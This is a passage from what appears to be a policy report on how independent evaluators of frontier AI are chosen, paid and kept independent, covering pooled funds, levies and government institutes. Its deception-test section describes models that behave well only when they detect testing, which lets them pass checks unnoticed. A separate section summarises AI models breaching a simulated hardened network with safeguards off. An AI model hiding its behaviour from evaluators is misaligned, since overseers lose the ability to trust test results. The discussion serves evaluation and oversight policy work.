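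The time a new evaluator needs to learn a developer's systems is a good reason to avoid short assignments, but a weak reason to let developers choose their evaluators. If learning the systems takes three months, it takes up a quarter of a one-year assignment but only a twelfth of a three-year one. A third party could assign evaluators for three years and forbid developers to dismiss them without good cause. The outgoing evaluator could also work alongside its successor for a few weeks and hand over its notes.

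Very long assignments have a drawback too, since returning auditors found slightly fewer violations in the factory study. That effect is small and comes from a different industry, so it isn't enough to decide whether assignments in AI should last three years or six.

### Political influence

Government selection, like the threat of losing a licence, gives evaluators a reason to please officials. The Commission would choose the experts, use their findings to enforce the law and decide on any fine. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's earlier appointments when judging independence, but doesn't limit how many times an expert can serve.

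Foreign developers could also see an evaluation they failed as industrial policy, even if it was fair. The largest developers the Commission oversees are American, and the open letter that Uuk summarises argued that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

A lottery gives officials less chance to favour or punish a particular developer, provided that someone else draws up the list. But it works badly with so few specialists, as the example with six evaluators shows. Until there are more, the regulator could publish its reasons for each appointment and have an outside panel review them. It could also let evaluators publish their findings without its approval, so that officials could not suppress an inconvenient result.

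### Competition on quality

Evaluators now compete for developers' business, and some of that competition is useful. A developer that wants to find its model's flaws has a reason to hire the most skilled evaluator and to drop one that runs outdated tests. If a third party assigned evaluators by simple lottery, a mediocre evaluator that met the minimum standard would get as much work as an excellent one, and might stop investing in better methods.

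Developers can probably recognise technical skill better than most regulators can. But competing for developers' business doesn't make evaluators stricter, as is also the case with licensed IVOs.

A third party could keep some competition by giving better evaluators a greater chance of selection. Suppose three evaluators qualify for a draw, and the regulator gives three tickets to the best, two tickets to the second best and one ticket to the weakest. Their chances would be 50%, 33% and 17%, so each would gain by improving, but the developer still could not choose its evaluator.

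Whoever hands out the lottery tickets would gain much of the influence that the lottery was meant to remove. Participants in the January workshop will consider whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade evaluators who work inside developers. Grades based on repeat tests would be harder to manipulate than grades based on reputation, but they would favour evaluators whose work is easy to repeat. An evaluator that specialises in judging whether a company's risk report is convincing would be hard to grade fairly.

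## Pooled funds and levies paid by developers

Even when someone else chooses a developer's evaluator, the question of who pays remains. In a pooled fund, developers pay into a common account, and the body that holds the money pays the evaluators. Developers still cover the cost, but what each one pays no longer depends on who evaluates it or what the evaluator finds.

Suppose five developers each owe the fund $10 million a year, and the fund spends $2 million evaluating one of them, Developer A. A owes the same $10 million whether the report is favorable or critical. Because the fund awards the contracts, A can't reward the evaluator with another one, and the evaluator now has a reason to please the fund.

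That helps only if the fund doesn't need to please A. Otherwise, the conflict of interest moves from the evaluator to the fund. If the contributors control the board, A can argue against rehiring a strict evaluator, and the other four may well agree, since that evaluator could examine them next. Even with an outside board, if A can stop paying, its departure would cost the fund a fifth of its income, and managers who worried about this might choose milder evaluators without anyone asking them to.

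Funding commitments several years ahead and a reserve worth about a year's spending could weaken the threat that developers will withdraw their money. A legal duty to pay would weaken it further. The Gujarat experiment didn't test its central pool separately from its other changes, so nobody knows how much a pool achieves by itself.

### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pool called the AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could add to the total. The fund would select and pay the evaluators.

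An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. To qualify, evaluators would need strong security and a record of finding weaknesses in models by attacking them. The fund would approve a set of evaluation methods and update it as the technology changed. An evaluator that worked with a single developer would have to hand over to another evaluator after a set period, much as auditors of listed companies do in the United Kingdom. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for developers that retaliate.

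The proposal doesn't explain who would appoint the non-profit's directors or what would happen to a developer that stopped paying, and the fund's independence depends heavily on both. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would also bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The founders could then shape the eligibility rules before anyone outside the industry had much influence. For example, a rule that favours a long track record would suit the evaluators that developers already know.

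Koivula and Tlaie put the yearly contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which is 0.05% of capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They note that this is close to what an S&P 500 company pays for its financial audit.

Contributions would rise with capital spending. Suppose four companies each spent $200 billion in a year, twice the top of that range. At 0.05%, each would owe $100 million and the fund would receive $400 million, several times the AISI's yearly funding. The fund would actually receive less, because the proposal would charge only for capital spending on general-purpose AI, and large technology companies also pay for things like warehouses and ordinary cloud services. If a quarter of the spending counted, the fund would receive $100 million. The original range seems to overstate contributions in the same way, since it applies the rate to all of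 the companies' capital spending.

Even the smaller sum would pay for a lot of evaluation. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. OpenAI covered that cost. A $100 million fund could pay 250 token bills of that size, though it would also have to pay staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI safety evaluation. If 300 people cost $400,000 each a year, including overheads, they would cost $120 million in total, so a fund that raised $400 million would probably not find enough qualified people to spend it all.

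### What to charge developers for

A charge on capital spending, which is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips, could miss developers that rent their computers. A developer that rents from a cloud company generally records the rent as an operating expense, and the machines count as the cloud company's capital spending. The developer could therefore train a frontier model and owe the fund almost nothing. If the cloud company raised its prices to recover the charge, its other customers, such as hospitals and shops, would help pay for evaluating the developer's model.

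Other bases would divide the bill very differently. The table shows three invented developers, and the rate on each line is set to raise $60 million in total. A and B do equal amounts of AI development, but A owns its data centres and sells many other products, while B rents its computers. C is a new company.

| Basis and rate | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 0.06% | $95 billion; pays $57 million | $4 billion; pays $2.4 million | $1 billion; pays $0.6 million |
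| AI development spending, 0.2% | $14 billion; pays $28 million | $14 billion; pays $28 million | $2 billion; pays $4 million |
| Revenue, 0.02% | $250 billion; pays $50 million | $49 billion; pays $9.8 million | $1 billion; pays $0.2 million |
| Training compute, $0.5 million per 10^26 operations | 50 × 10^26; pays $25 million | 60 × 10^26; pays $30 million | 10 × 10^26; pays $5 million |
| Fee of $6 million per model | 4 models; pays $24 million | 4 models; pays $24 million | 2 models; pays $12 million |

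Under the charge on capital spending, B pays less than a twentieth of what A pays for the same amount of development. A charge on development spending would be the same for both. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a definition of development spending that a levy could use. It covers money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether a company records the money as an expense or as capital, so it would include rent for training computers. The bill uses the definition only to decide which developers are large.

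The definition would need one change, to exclude developers' own spending on security and evaluation, which a levy shouldn't discourage. Companies would also have to divide the cost of computers used both to train models and to serve customers, and they would have an incentive to assign as much as possible to serving customers. The rate would have to be higher than Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05%. A developer that just meets the bill's upper spending threshold spends $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so at 0.05% it would owe less than $1.7 million a year. Raising $10 million a year from it would take 0.3%.

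Revenue is easier to check because large companies publish audited accounts, but much of A's revenue has nothing to do with AI. A research company that spent billions before selling anything would pay very little. King found the same gap in the FRONTIER Act's thresholds.

One advantage of basing a charge on training compute is that several laws already use it to define a frontier model. But Brundage and colleagues point out that the computing a model uses while answering questions has become more important to what it can do. A charge based only on training compute would not cover this later use.

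In the example, a fee per model takes 0.6% of C's development budget but only about 0.17% of A's or B's, although it looks fair because each model needs evaluating. Developers could also avoid the fee by calling a new model an update. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that evaluators should reassess updated versions and keep checking systems after release, so a fund that charged only for new models would collect nothing for much of this work. Development spending seems the best of these bases for frontier AI, despite the bookkeeping it requires.

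The designers of a fund must also decide whether to fix the levy's rate or the total it raises. With a fixed rate, income grows with investment, as Koivula and Tlaie intend, but it also rises when chip prices rise and falls in a downturn, regardless of what evaluations cost that year. Setting a budget first and dividing it among developers raises roughly what the work needs, but whoever approves the budget can underfund it.

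### A voluntary pool: the AI Safety Fund

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that their Assessment Fund could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which dates from October 2023. The existing fund has a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. That total is about as much as the Assessment Fund would collect each year from a single company at the low end of its range.

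The Safety Fund makes research grants and doesn't send evaluators to examine particular developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, which share more than $5 million. SecureBio received a grant to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Apollo Research received one to build monitors that detect scheming. FAR.AI also received a grant.

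Pooling money can change what counts as a conflict of interest. Apollo refuses separate grants from developers it evaluates, but it accepted a grant from the Safety Fund, to which OpenAI and Anthropic contributed. It presumably regards a grant from a common pool as different. That is reasonable if neither company influenced the award, but this is harder for outsiders to judge now than when the fund began.

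The Meridian Institute ran the fund at the time of the first grants, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the independent administrator. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. Meridian's role was already ending when Koivula and Tlaie cited it at the end of July as a precedent for independent administration.

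Nothing suggests that the Forum has favoured lenient evaluators, and it has less reason to do so when it funds research than it would if it funded evaluations of its own members. But the fund lost its independent administrator because one organisation closed, and no law required the members to find another. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety.

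### Compulsory dues to an industry body

A law could make developers join and fund an industry body. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) takes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as the model. FINRA is a private body that American brokerage firms must join. It writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and industry fees cover its $1.3 billion budget.

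For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's official body. Developers above certain thresholds for computing power, revenue or research spending would have to join. Their fees would fund the Forum's work, so it wouldn't depend on Congress for annual funding and could offer higher salaries than government pay scales allow.

Members couldn't withdraw from such a body, but each would have much more financial influence over it than a brokerage firm has over FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so the average one supplies about 0.03% of its budget. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, so each would supply about 8% if they paid equally.

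Each developer would also have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency would have to approve. Thomas doesn't say how many independent directors there should be. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry. With twelve developers on the board, the same rule would require at least 13 independent directors. Letting the developers share two or three seats would be simpler.

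The dues would help evaluators only if the body spent them on evaluations. Thomas suggests that the body could audit developers itself or keep using outside auditors, and includes third-party auditing among the rules it might adopt. Under such a rule, each developer might still hire and pay its own auditor, and the dues would go to the people writing the rules.

### Levies set by law

New York has enacted a levy on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they must pay the full cost of administering the law. A developer that hasn't paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

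The money will support a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. RAISE requires no outside audit, so the levy has no evaluators to fund. The office could arguably use some of the money to hire experts to check developers' reports.

The Act divides the cost "in pro rata shares", but the clause doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. That matters a lot to smaller developers. If the office cost $10 million a year and only two developers qualified, one with revenue of $1 billion and the other with $399 billion, the smaller one would pay $5 million under equal shares but $25,000 under shares based on revenue.

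The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary a much narrower power to charge fees. Large developers would file a yearly statement listing their owners and contact details, and the Under Secretary would charge them enough to cover the cost of running the register of these statements. A developer that paid late could face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The fee couldn't pay for IVO assessments, or even for the Under Secretary's oversight of IVOs, and the bill authorises no other funding for the office.

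The earlier draft included more funding. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus the power to charge fees to IVOs and large developers. CAISI's current appropriation is $15 million, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). But the draft required each large developer to retain its own IVO, so the fees would have strengthened CAISI as the licensing body without making it an intermediary between developers and their evaluators. Fees on IVOs would also have made it more expensive to become one.

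Levies in other industries usually pay for supervision too. For example, American public companies pay compulsory fees that support the PCAOB, but they still hire and pay their own auditors. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest online platforms for supervising them, up to 0.05% of a platform's worldwide net income. The UK's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, recover its costs from large online services through fees linked to their worldwide revenue.

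None of these is a fund for evaluators of frontier models. The European cap would also be a poor fit for a levy on AI developers, because a company that spent more than it earned would owe nothing. To pay evaluators from a levy, a legislature would have to write that purpose into the law and name the body that awards the work.

### Free riders and competition law

Developers can benefit from a voluntary fund without paying into it. If one of five equal contributors leaves, it saves $10 million a year, and the fund still has $40 million a year to develop tests that anyone can use. The other four may then question whether to keep paying. Thomas noted in April 2026 that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so even a fund that every member supported would have been missing one major developer.

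The fund could respond by testing the public models of developers that don't contribute and publishing the results, but it would need their consent to examine anything that isn't public. A levy addresses free riding only within its jurisdiction. New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a foreign developer with no business there would escape it.

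Rivals that jointly decide which evaluators get work, and at what price, may also break competition law. An evaluator that the fund turned down could accuse the contributors of organising a boycott. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent non-profit would help address such concerns. It would help most if the non-profit made the decisions itself and kept each developer's release dates and test results from the others. Thomas prefers a statute, pointing out that FINRA can coordinate standards among competitors without antitrust liability because Congress wrote the structure into law.

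### Smaller developers

Thomas argues that fees and compliance costs would do little to protect established developers from newcomers, because the computing for frontier models already costs billions of dollars. This argument is reasonable for a charge that rises with spending. In the earlier example, C pays $4 million of its $2 billion budget under a 0.2% charge on development spending, which is unlikely to decide whether C survives. Under the fee per model, C pays three times as much.

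An allowance would reduce the burden further. If each developer paid nothing on its first $1 billion of development spending, C's bill would fall by half to $2 million, while A's and B's would each fall from $28 million to $26 million. The fund would lose $6 million, or a tenth of its income. Companies that spend less than $1 billion would pay nothing, but the fund could still evaluate any of their models that seemed dangerous.

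### Capture of the whole fund

Developers who pay into a pooled fund still share a preference for lenient evaluators, and they can act on it without vetoing a strict one. A board that favoured its contributors could spend generously on standard capability tests and leave almost nothing for examining how companies monitor their own systems, while each grant still looked defensible.

Thomas replies that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal public process would be an improvement. It probably would, but a levy doesn't require giving developers seats on the board that spends it. The fund could ask them for technical advice, publish that advice, and leave the decisions to directors with no ties to the industry.

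A single fund would also become the main customer of many evaluators, so an evaluator that fell out with the fund's managers might have no other source of work. If the managers misjudged which risks mattered, evaluators might neglect the same risks at every developer. The fund could reserve part of its budget for work that evaluators propose themselves and have a separate panel judge the proposals, so that ideas the managers dislike could still be funded.

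Developers can also put pressure on a fund through the law that finances it. US drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of new medicines, and Congress renews the fee programme every five years, after the regulator has negotiated with the industry over what it will deliver in return. If a levy on AI developers had no expiry date, the fund would avoid this regular bargaining, but Congress would have fewer occasions to correct a badly run fund.

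## Government institutes: testing in-house or funding outside evaluators

A compulsory levy needs a new law, but a government can pay for evaluations out of ordinary taxes straight away. It can employ testers in its own institute, or it can pay outside evaluators through grants, contracts or prizes. A grant usually supports work the evaluator proposed, while a contract buys work the government specified. A prize pays only for results, so contestants cover their own costs until one of them wins. Prizes therefore suit inventing a new test better than spending weeks evaluating a confidential model.

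Public funding frees evaluators from relying on developers' fees, but makes them depend on ministers and officials, who may also prefer some findings to others. In Britain and the United States, developers still generally decide whether evaluators can test an unreleased model.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and says ten other countries now have similar bodies.

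AISI is a directorate of a ministry, so ministers could reorganise it or cut its £66 million annual funding without new legislation. It also has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that its way of working, centred on early access, has been under threat.

AISI has put some of these relationships in writing, for example in a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind. Such memorandums normally record what two organisations intend to do together and are not legally binding. If a developer refused to give AISI access to its next model, AISI could complain to ministers or make the refusal public, but could not order the company to cooperate.

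A government institute that takes no money from developers can therefore still share METR's problem: a developer might respond to a harsh report by denying it access to the next model. AISI has more bargaining power than METR, though, because developers want good relations with the British government, and some may prefer helping AISI to facing a law that requires testing. That advantage shrinks if developers decide no such law is coming.

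### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a hacking test that used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

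*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design of Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's Windows network has separate parts for corporate systems, management and research. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines.

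Each model started on a computer with a network connection but no login details for the company. It had to recover the password hash, a scrambled version of the password, for the main administrator account in the research network. That would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI gave the models only this objective.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
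|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

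Several features of the test made the attack easier. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary user should not expect the same help. No people or AI systems were responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. However, Zorz reports that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

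Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this one network but much weaker evidence about how often GPT-6.2 Astra would break into others.

At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, whereas AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Most of the expense is therefore staff time before the first run, which a public institute can spread over every developer's models. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. But once the best models always solve a range, evaluators can rank them on it only by time and cost, so AISI will have to keep building new ones. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

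### Confirming the developer's own warning

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's risk policy. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy closely fits this description, although it is a simulation.

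OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra the rating when it launched the model in November, so AISI's test confirmed a warning the developer had made itself. As Leicht argues, alarming capability results can also be good publicity. The result is valuable, but it is a weak test of AISI's independence. A better test would be a case in which AISI thought a model was more dangerous than its developer admitted.

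The timing also limited the test's value to the public. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, ending on 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later and may have learned the results in time to use them. Customers had no access to the results at launch, because AISI published its report about two weeks afterward.

The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, helped review its security design. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a tribute from AISI thanking the company for designing and building earlier ranges. On 5 November, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would bring OpenAI's security tools to its own customers.

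Nothing suggests that this affected the result. SpecterOps was hired to build a network, and it is hard to see how a range with no planted weakness could have been designed to favor one company's model. But the case shows that a government can keep its own staff free of conflicts of interest and still introduce one through a contractor. A sensible contract would require the contractor to report any new deal with a developer, and AISI could disclose the deal in its report.

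### CAISI's difficult year

The US institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration renamed it and moved its emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. CAISI develops technical standards and methods for testing models, and assesses cybersecurity risks.

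In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Such access is still voluntary. A 2026 executive order asks but does not require developers to submit new models for review.

CAISI lost two directors in about three months. The first, Collin Burns, left in April after less than a week. Officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute, according to a *Washington Post* account relayed in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July without a public explanation. Mullick (2026) reported in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* that Raman would take over, but in November ABC News reported in *Staff at the US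 center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISI still had no permanent leader. Its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

The Burns case is awkward for anyone who favours strict independence rules. Recent work for a developer is a conflict of interest, and Brundage and colleagues would restrict such a person's role in an audit of that developer. But if the account is right, officials objected to one particular company. A published rule covering former staff of every developer would make it easier to tell a proper exclusion from a political one.

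The government also made its biggest decisions about frontier models that summer without giving CAISI a central role. In June the Commerce Department used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the ban by the end of the month, when the Commerce Secretary said he was satisfied with the company's security plans. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities, and did not name CAISI among the agencies taking part. An institute can run excellent tests and still have little influence if the officials with legal powers do not use the results.

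### Grants, contracts and tenders

The UK also funds outside organisations. In 2024 AISI opened a grant programme on risks to society from the spread of AI, such as deepfakes and failures in finance or healthcare. The first round offered £4 million, with up to £200,000 per project, and was open to UK-based organisations, which could bring in partners abroad. In September 2025 the government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of checking AI systems. Both schemes help to build methods and train people, but neither assigns evaluators to examine specific developers.

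The European Commission's €9.08 million tender comes closer to that, since FAR.AI's team can work on assessments of frontier models under the EU AI Act. But its six parts average only about €1.5 million each, and the whole tender is small compared with AISI's annual budget.

Funding outside evaluators lets a government use people it could not hire. A specialist company can pay market salaries, and a university can lend a virologist for two months. The government can also end a contract more easily than it can close a department. But it loses much of what the contractor learned when the contract ends, and officials with little expertise of their own may be unable to tell whether the work was good.

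Evaluators who depend on grants also want the next one, and a ministry that disliked a finding could turn down their application without giving the real reason. Multi-year grants would help, as would an outside panel to judge applications and a contract that let evaluators publish without the ministry's approval.

### Four ways to develop an evaluation

A government institute can use its own staff for some tests and outsiders for others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford memo, compares four ways to develop an evaluation, which here means designing the test rather than running it.

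| Who develops it | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Secure, independent, can use classified information | Expensive; does not help outside evaluators grow |
| Institute together with contractors | Specialist skills; easy to oversee; can use classified information | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Outside evaluators with grants | Room to experiment; several teams can repeat the work | Less quality control and public accountability |
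| AI company | Great expertise; cheap | Conflict of interest; little oversight |

The grants in the third row could come from a public body, a foundation or an AI company. Company money would bring back the conflict of interest, so the source of the funding matters as much as its form.

The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing among these approaches, though its list numbers eight. Four concern the risk:

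- how rare the necessary subject knowledge is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgently someone needs the test
- how important it is that the test's developer wants to prevent the harm.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it takes
- what it costs
- what technical skills it needs
- how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works.

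Thurnherr and colleagues apply their selection criteria in two steps. They first rule out candidates who could not do the job, then consider which of the rest would be fastest and which are independent enough, given how serious the risk is. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether it would notice if that candidate ran a bad test, and how long that would take.

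The criteria have no weights, so two officials could apply them honestly and disagree. Employees of Apollo Research, SecureBio and AISI helped write the memo, and those organisations could gain work or funding from its advice. This is a reason to examine closely the suggestion that governments should fund more outside evaluators, though it does not make the advice wrong.

### Public and private auditors in nine industries

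In a related 2024 Oxford paper, *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues examined who should run the tests as well as who should design them. They compared nine existing auditing systems, including those for aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They scored each industry on features such as how much it could harm outsiders, how uncertain the risks were, how sensitive the information was and how hard it was to verify a company's claims.

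Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the industry. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies and company staff both gather evidence, but the public bodies judge it.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially tests that need some or full access to a model's inner workings. They think private evaluators under public oversight could more efficiently examine a company's governance and security, and run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. They reason that public bodies tend to be more independent and can get security clearances but adapt slowly, while evaluators chosen by the company adapt faster but have a reason to be lenient. Evaluators appointed by a public body fall in between, though the researchers warn that many have conflicts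 of interest in practice because they also sell consulting.

The paper describes what these industries do but does not show what works, because Stein and colleagues did not measure the quality of the audits and nine cases are too few to separate one cause from another. An industry might have public auditors because of a past scandal or a strong lobby rather than because they do the job better. The two Oxford papers also share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

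By these standards, AISI could have left Zero Energy to outsiders. Thurnherr and colleagues propose funding several outside teams to develop tests of cyber misuse that need only a model's inputs and outputs, and perhaps requiring AI companies to develop some too. AISI's choice still makes sense because it needed a version of the model with safeguards off, and because a report on new ways to break into widely used software could help criminals. Working with SpecterOps was in effect the second approach in the table.

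### A bioweapons test

Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should themselves develop the test for whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Testers would need to compare the model's answers with classified knowledge, and they would try to break its safeguards with extensive access to the model. Most outside evaluators could not legally see the classified material, and the government already employs weapons experts.

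The drawback is that nobody outside can check the result. If ministers announced that a model had passed, independent scientists would have to take their word for it, and so would the developer if the model failed. The memo suggests that one country's institute might carry out highly critical evaluations for others. A close ally with cleared staff could also repeat part of the test, which would at least give a second opinion.

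Much less of the work needs secrecy than the subject suggests. A model could also help by explaining published biology to someone who couldn't follow it alone. To test that, researchers can give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, let one group use the model, and compare how they do. This takes knowledge of biology but no classified information and usually no special access. For such tests, Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several outside teams, partly because a model might help in so many ways that one team would probably think of only some of them.

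### A deception test

The memo does not work through the harder case of deception, such as when a model behaves well only if it detects signs of testing. This case favours outside evaluators, because the work requires no classified knowledge and much of the expertise is outside government, at organisations such as Apollo Research and METR.

Two other criteria favour the government. Thurnherr and colleagues note that deception is difficult to assess without methods that examine a model's inner workings, and developers are more reluctant to give outsiders that kind of access. An official who received a finished deception test from a grant holder also could not easily tell whether it worked, because a model that passes may be honest or may have recognised the test.

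Joint development is probably the best approach. Outside specialists would design the test with the institute's staff, the institute would obtain access to the model and run the test, and a second outside team would look for ways a deceptive model could pass. The memo also suggests that a public body could negotiate access on an evaluator's behalf, so the evaluator would depend less on the developer's goodwill. This works only if the institute can get access itself. The institute would also need to decide whether specialists who sell evaluations to the developer may take part, since excluding them all could leave very few.

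Both examples depend on a competent institute. AISI could plausibly do its share today. CAISI would find it harder while it has no permanent leader and does not publish. If the US government wanted a deception test soon, it might do better to fund two outside teams and let them decide how to do the work.

### Pay, politics and promotion

The usual objection to testing in-house is that public salaries are too low. AISI pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has drawn top technical people into government. Interesting work and early access to models probably make up for some of the lower pay. But developers can raise their offers at any time, and an institute that loses the five people who understand its cyber ranges cannot replace them by advertising at the same salary. Contractors cost more per day, but a government pays them only while it needs them.

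Political control is a more serious worry, because it affects which findings the public sees. In September AISI's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the British government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This should help warnings reach ministers quickly, but it might also make it harder for her to publish a result that reflected badly on the government policy she advises on. CAISI is in a worse position because its staff report to the White House and it publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is influencing its work.

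Both institutes also belong to departments that want their country's AI industry to grow. A failed safety test could delay a product or drive away investment that the department is trying to attract. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Moving the evaluators to a separate agency, with a duty to publish and a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss, would reduce this conflict of interest. But the evaluators might lose some of the informal contact with companies that they rely on while access is voluntary.

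Funding outside teams is useful partly as insurance against these problems. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget fell. CAISI's experience shows that a change of leadership or political favour could have the same effect. A government that spent a fifth of its evaluation budget on multi-year contracts with outside teams would preserve some expertise if its own institute stopped working. Those teams would still need other income, because a government that neglected its institute might also cancel their contracts.

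### A US office with no budget

The FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary other duties besides licensing IVOs and reading their reports. Within 180 days of enactment, the office would have to write the rules for IVOs, set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and create a confidential system for reporting incidents. It would also advise the Commerce Secretary on emergency orders to restrict a model.

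Critics of the bill point out that it provides neither a budget for this work nor any special power to hire technical staff. The earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. If one employee costs $400,000 a year including overheads, $100 million would support 250 people, compared with 37 on CAISI's present $15 million. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States could need hundreds.

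Even with the $100 million authorised, Congress would have had to appropriate it in a separate spending law, and it could still fund the new office that way. Until it did, the Under Secretary would have to borrow staff and money from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, with only six months to write the rules.

If the office were weak, that would matter most when it had to check the IVOs. If the Under Secretary had two of ten assessments repeated each year at $2 million each, and the government had to pay, the $4 million cost would be more than a quarter of CAISI's appropriation. Without repeat assessments, officials would mostly be reading reports from evaluators chosen by the developers.

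CAISI could supply some of the missing expertise, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention it. A separate bill from Obernolte would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved that bill in June. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the Commerce Department would have one office with testers and another with the power to license evaluators, but the two would have no legal duty to work together.

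## Philanthropic funding of evaluators

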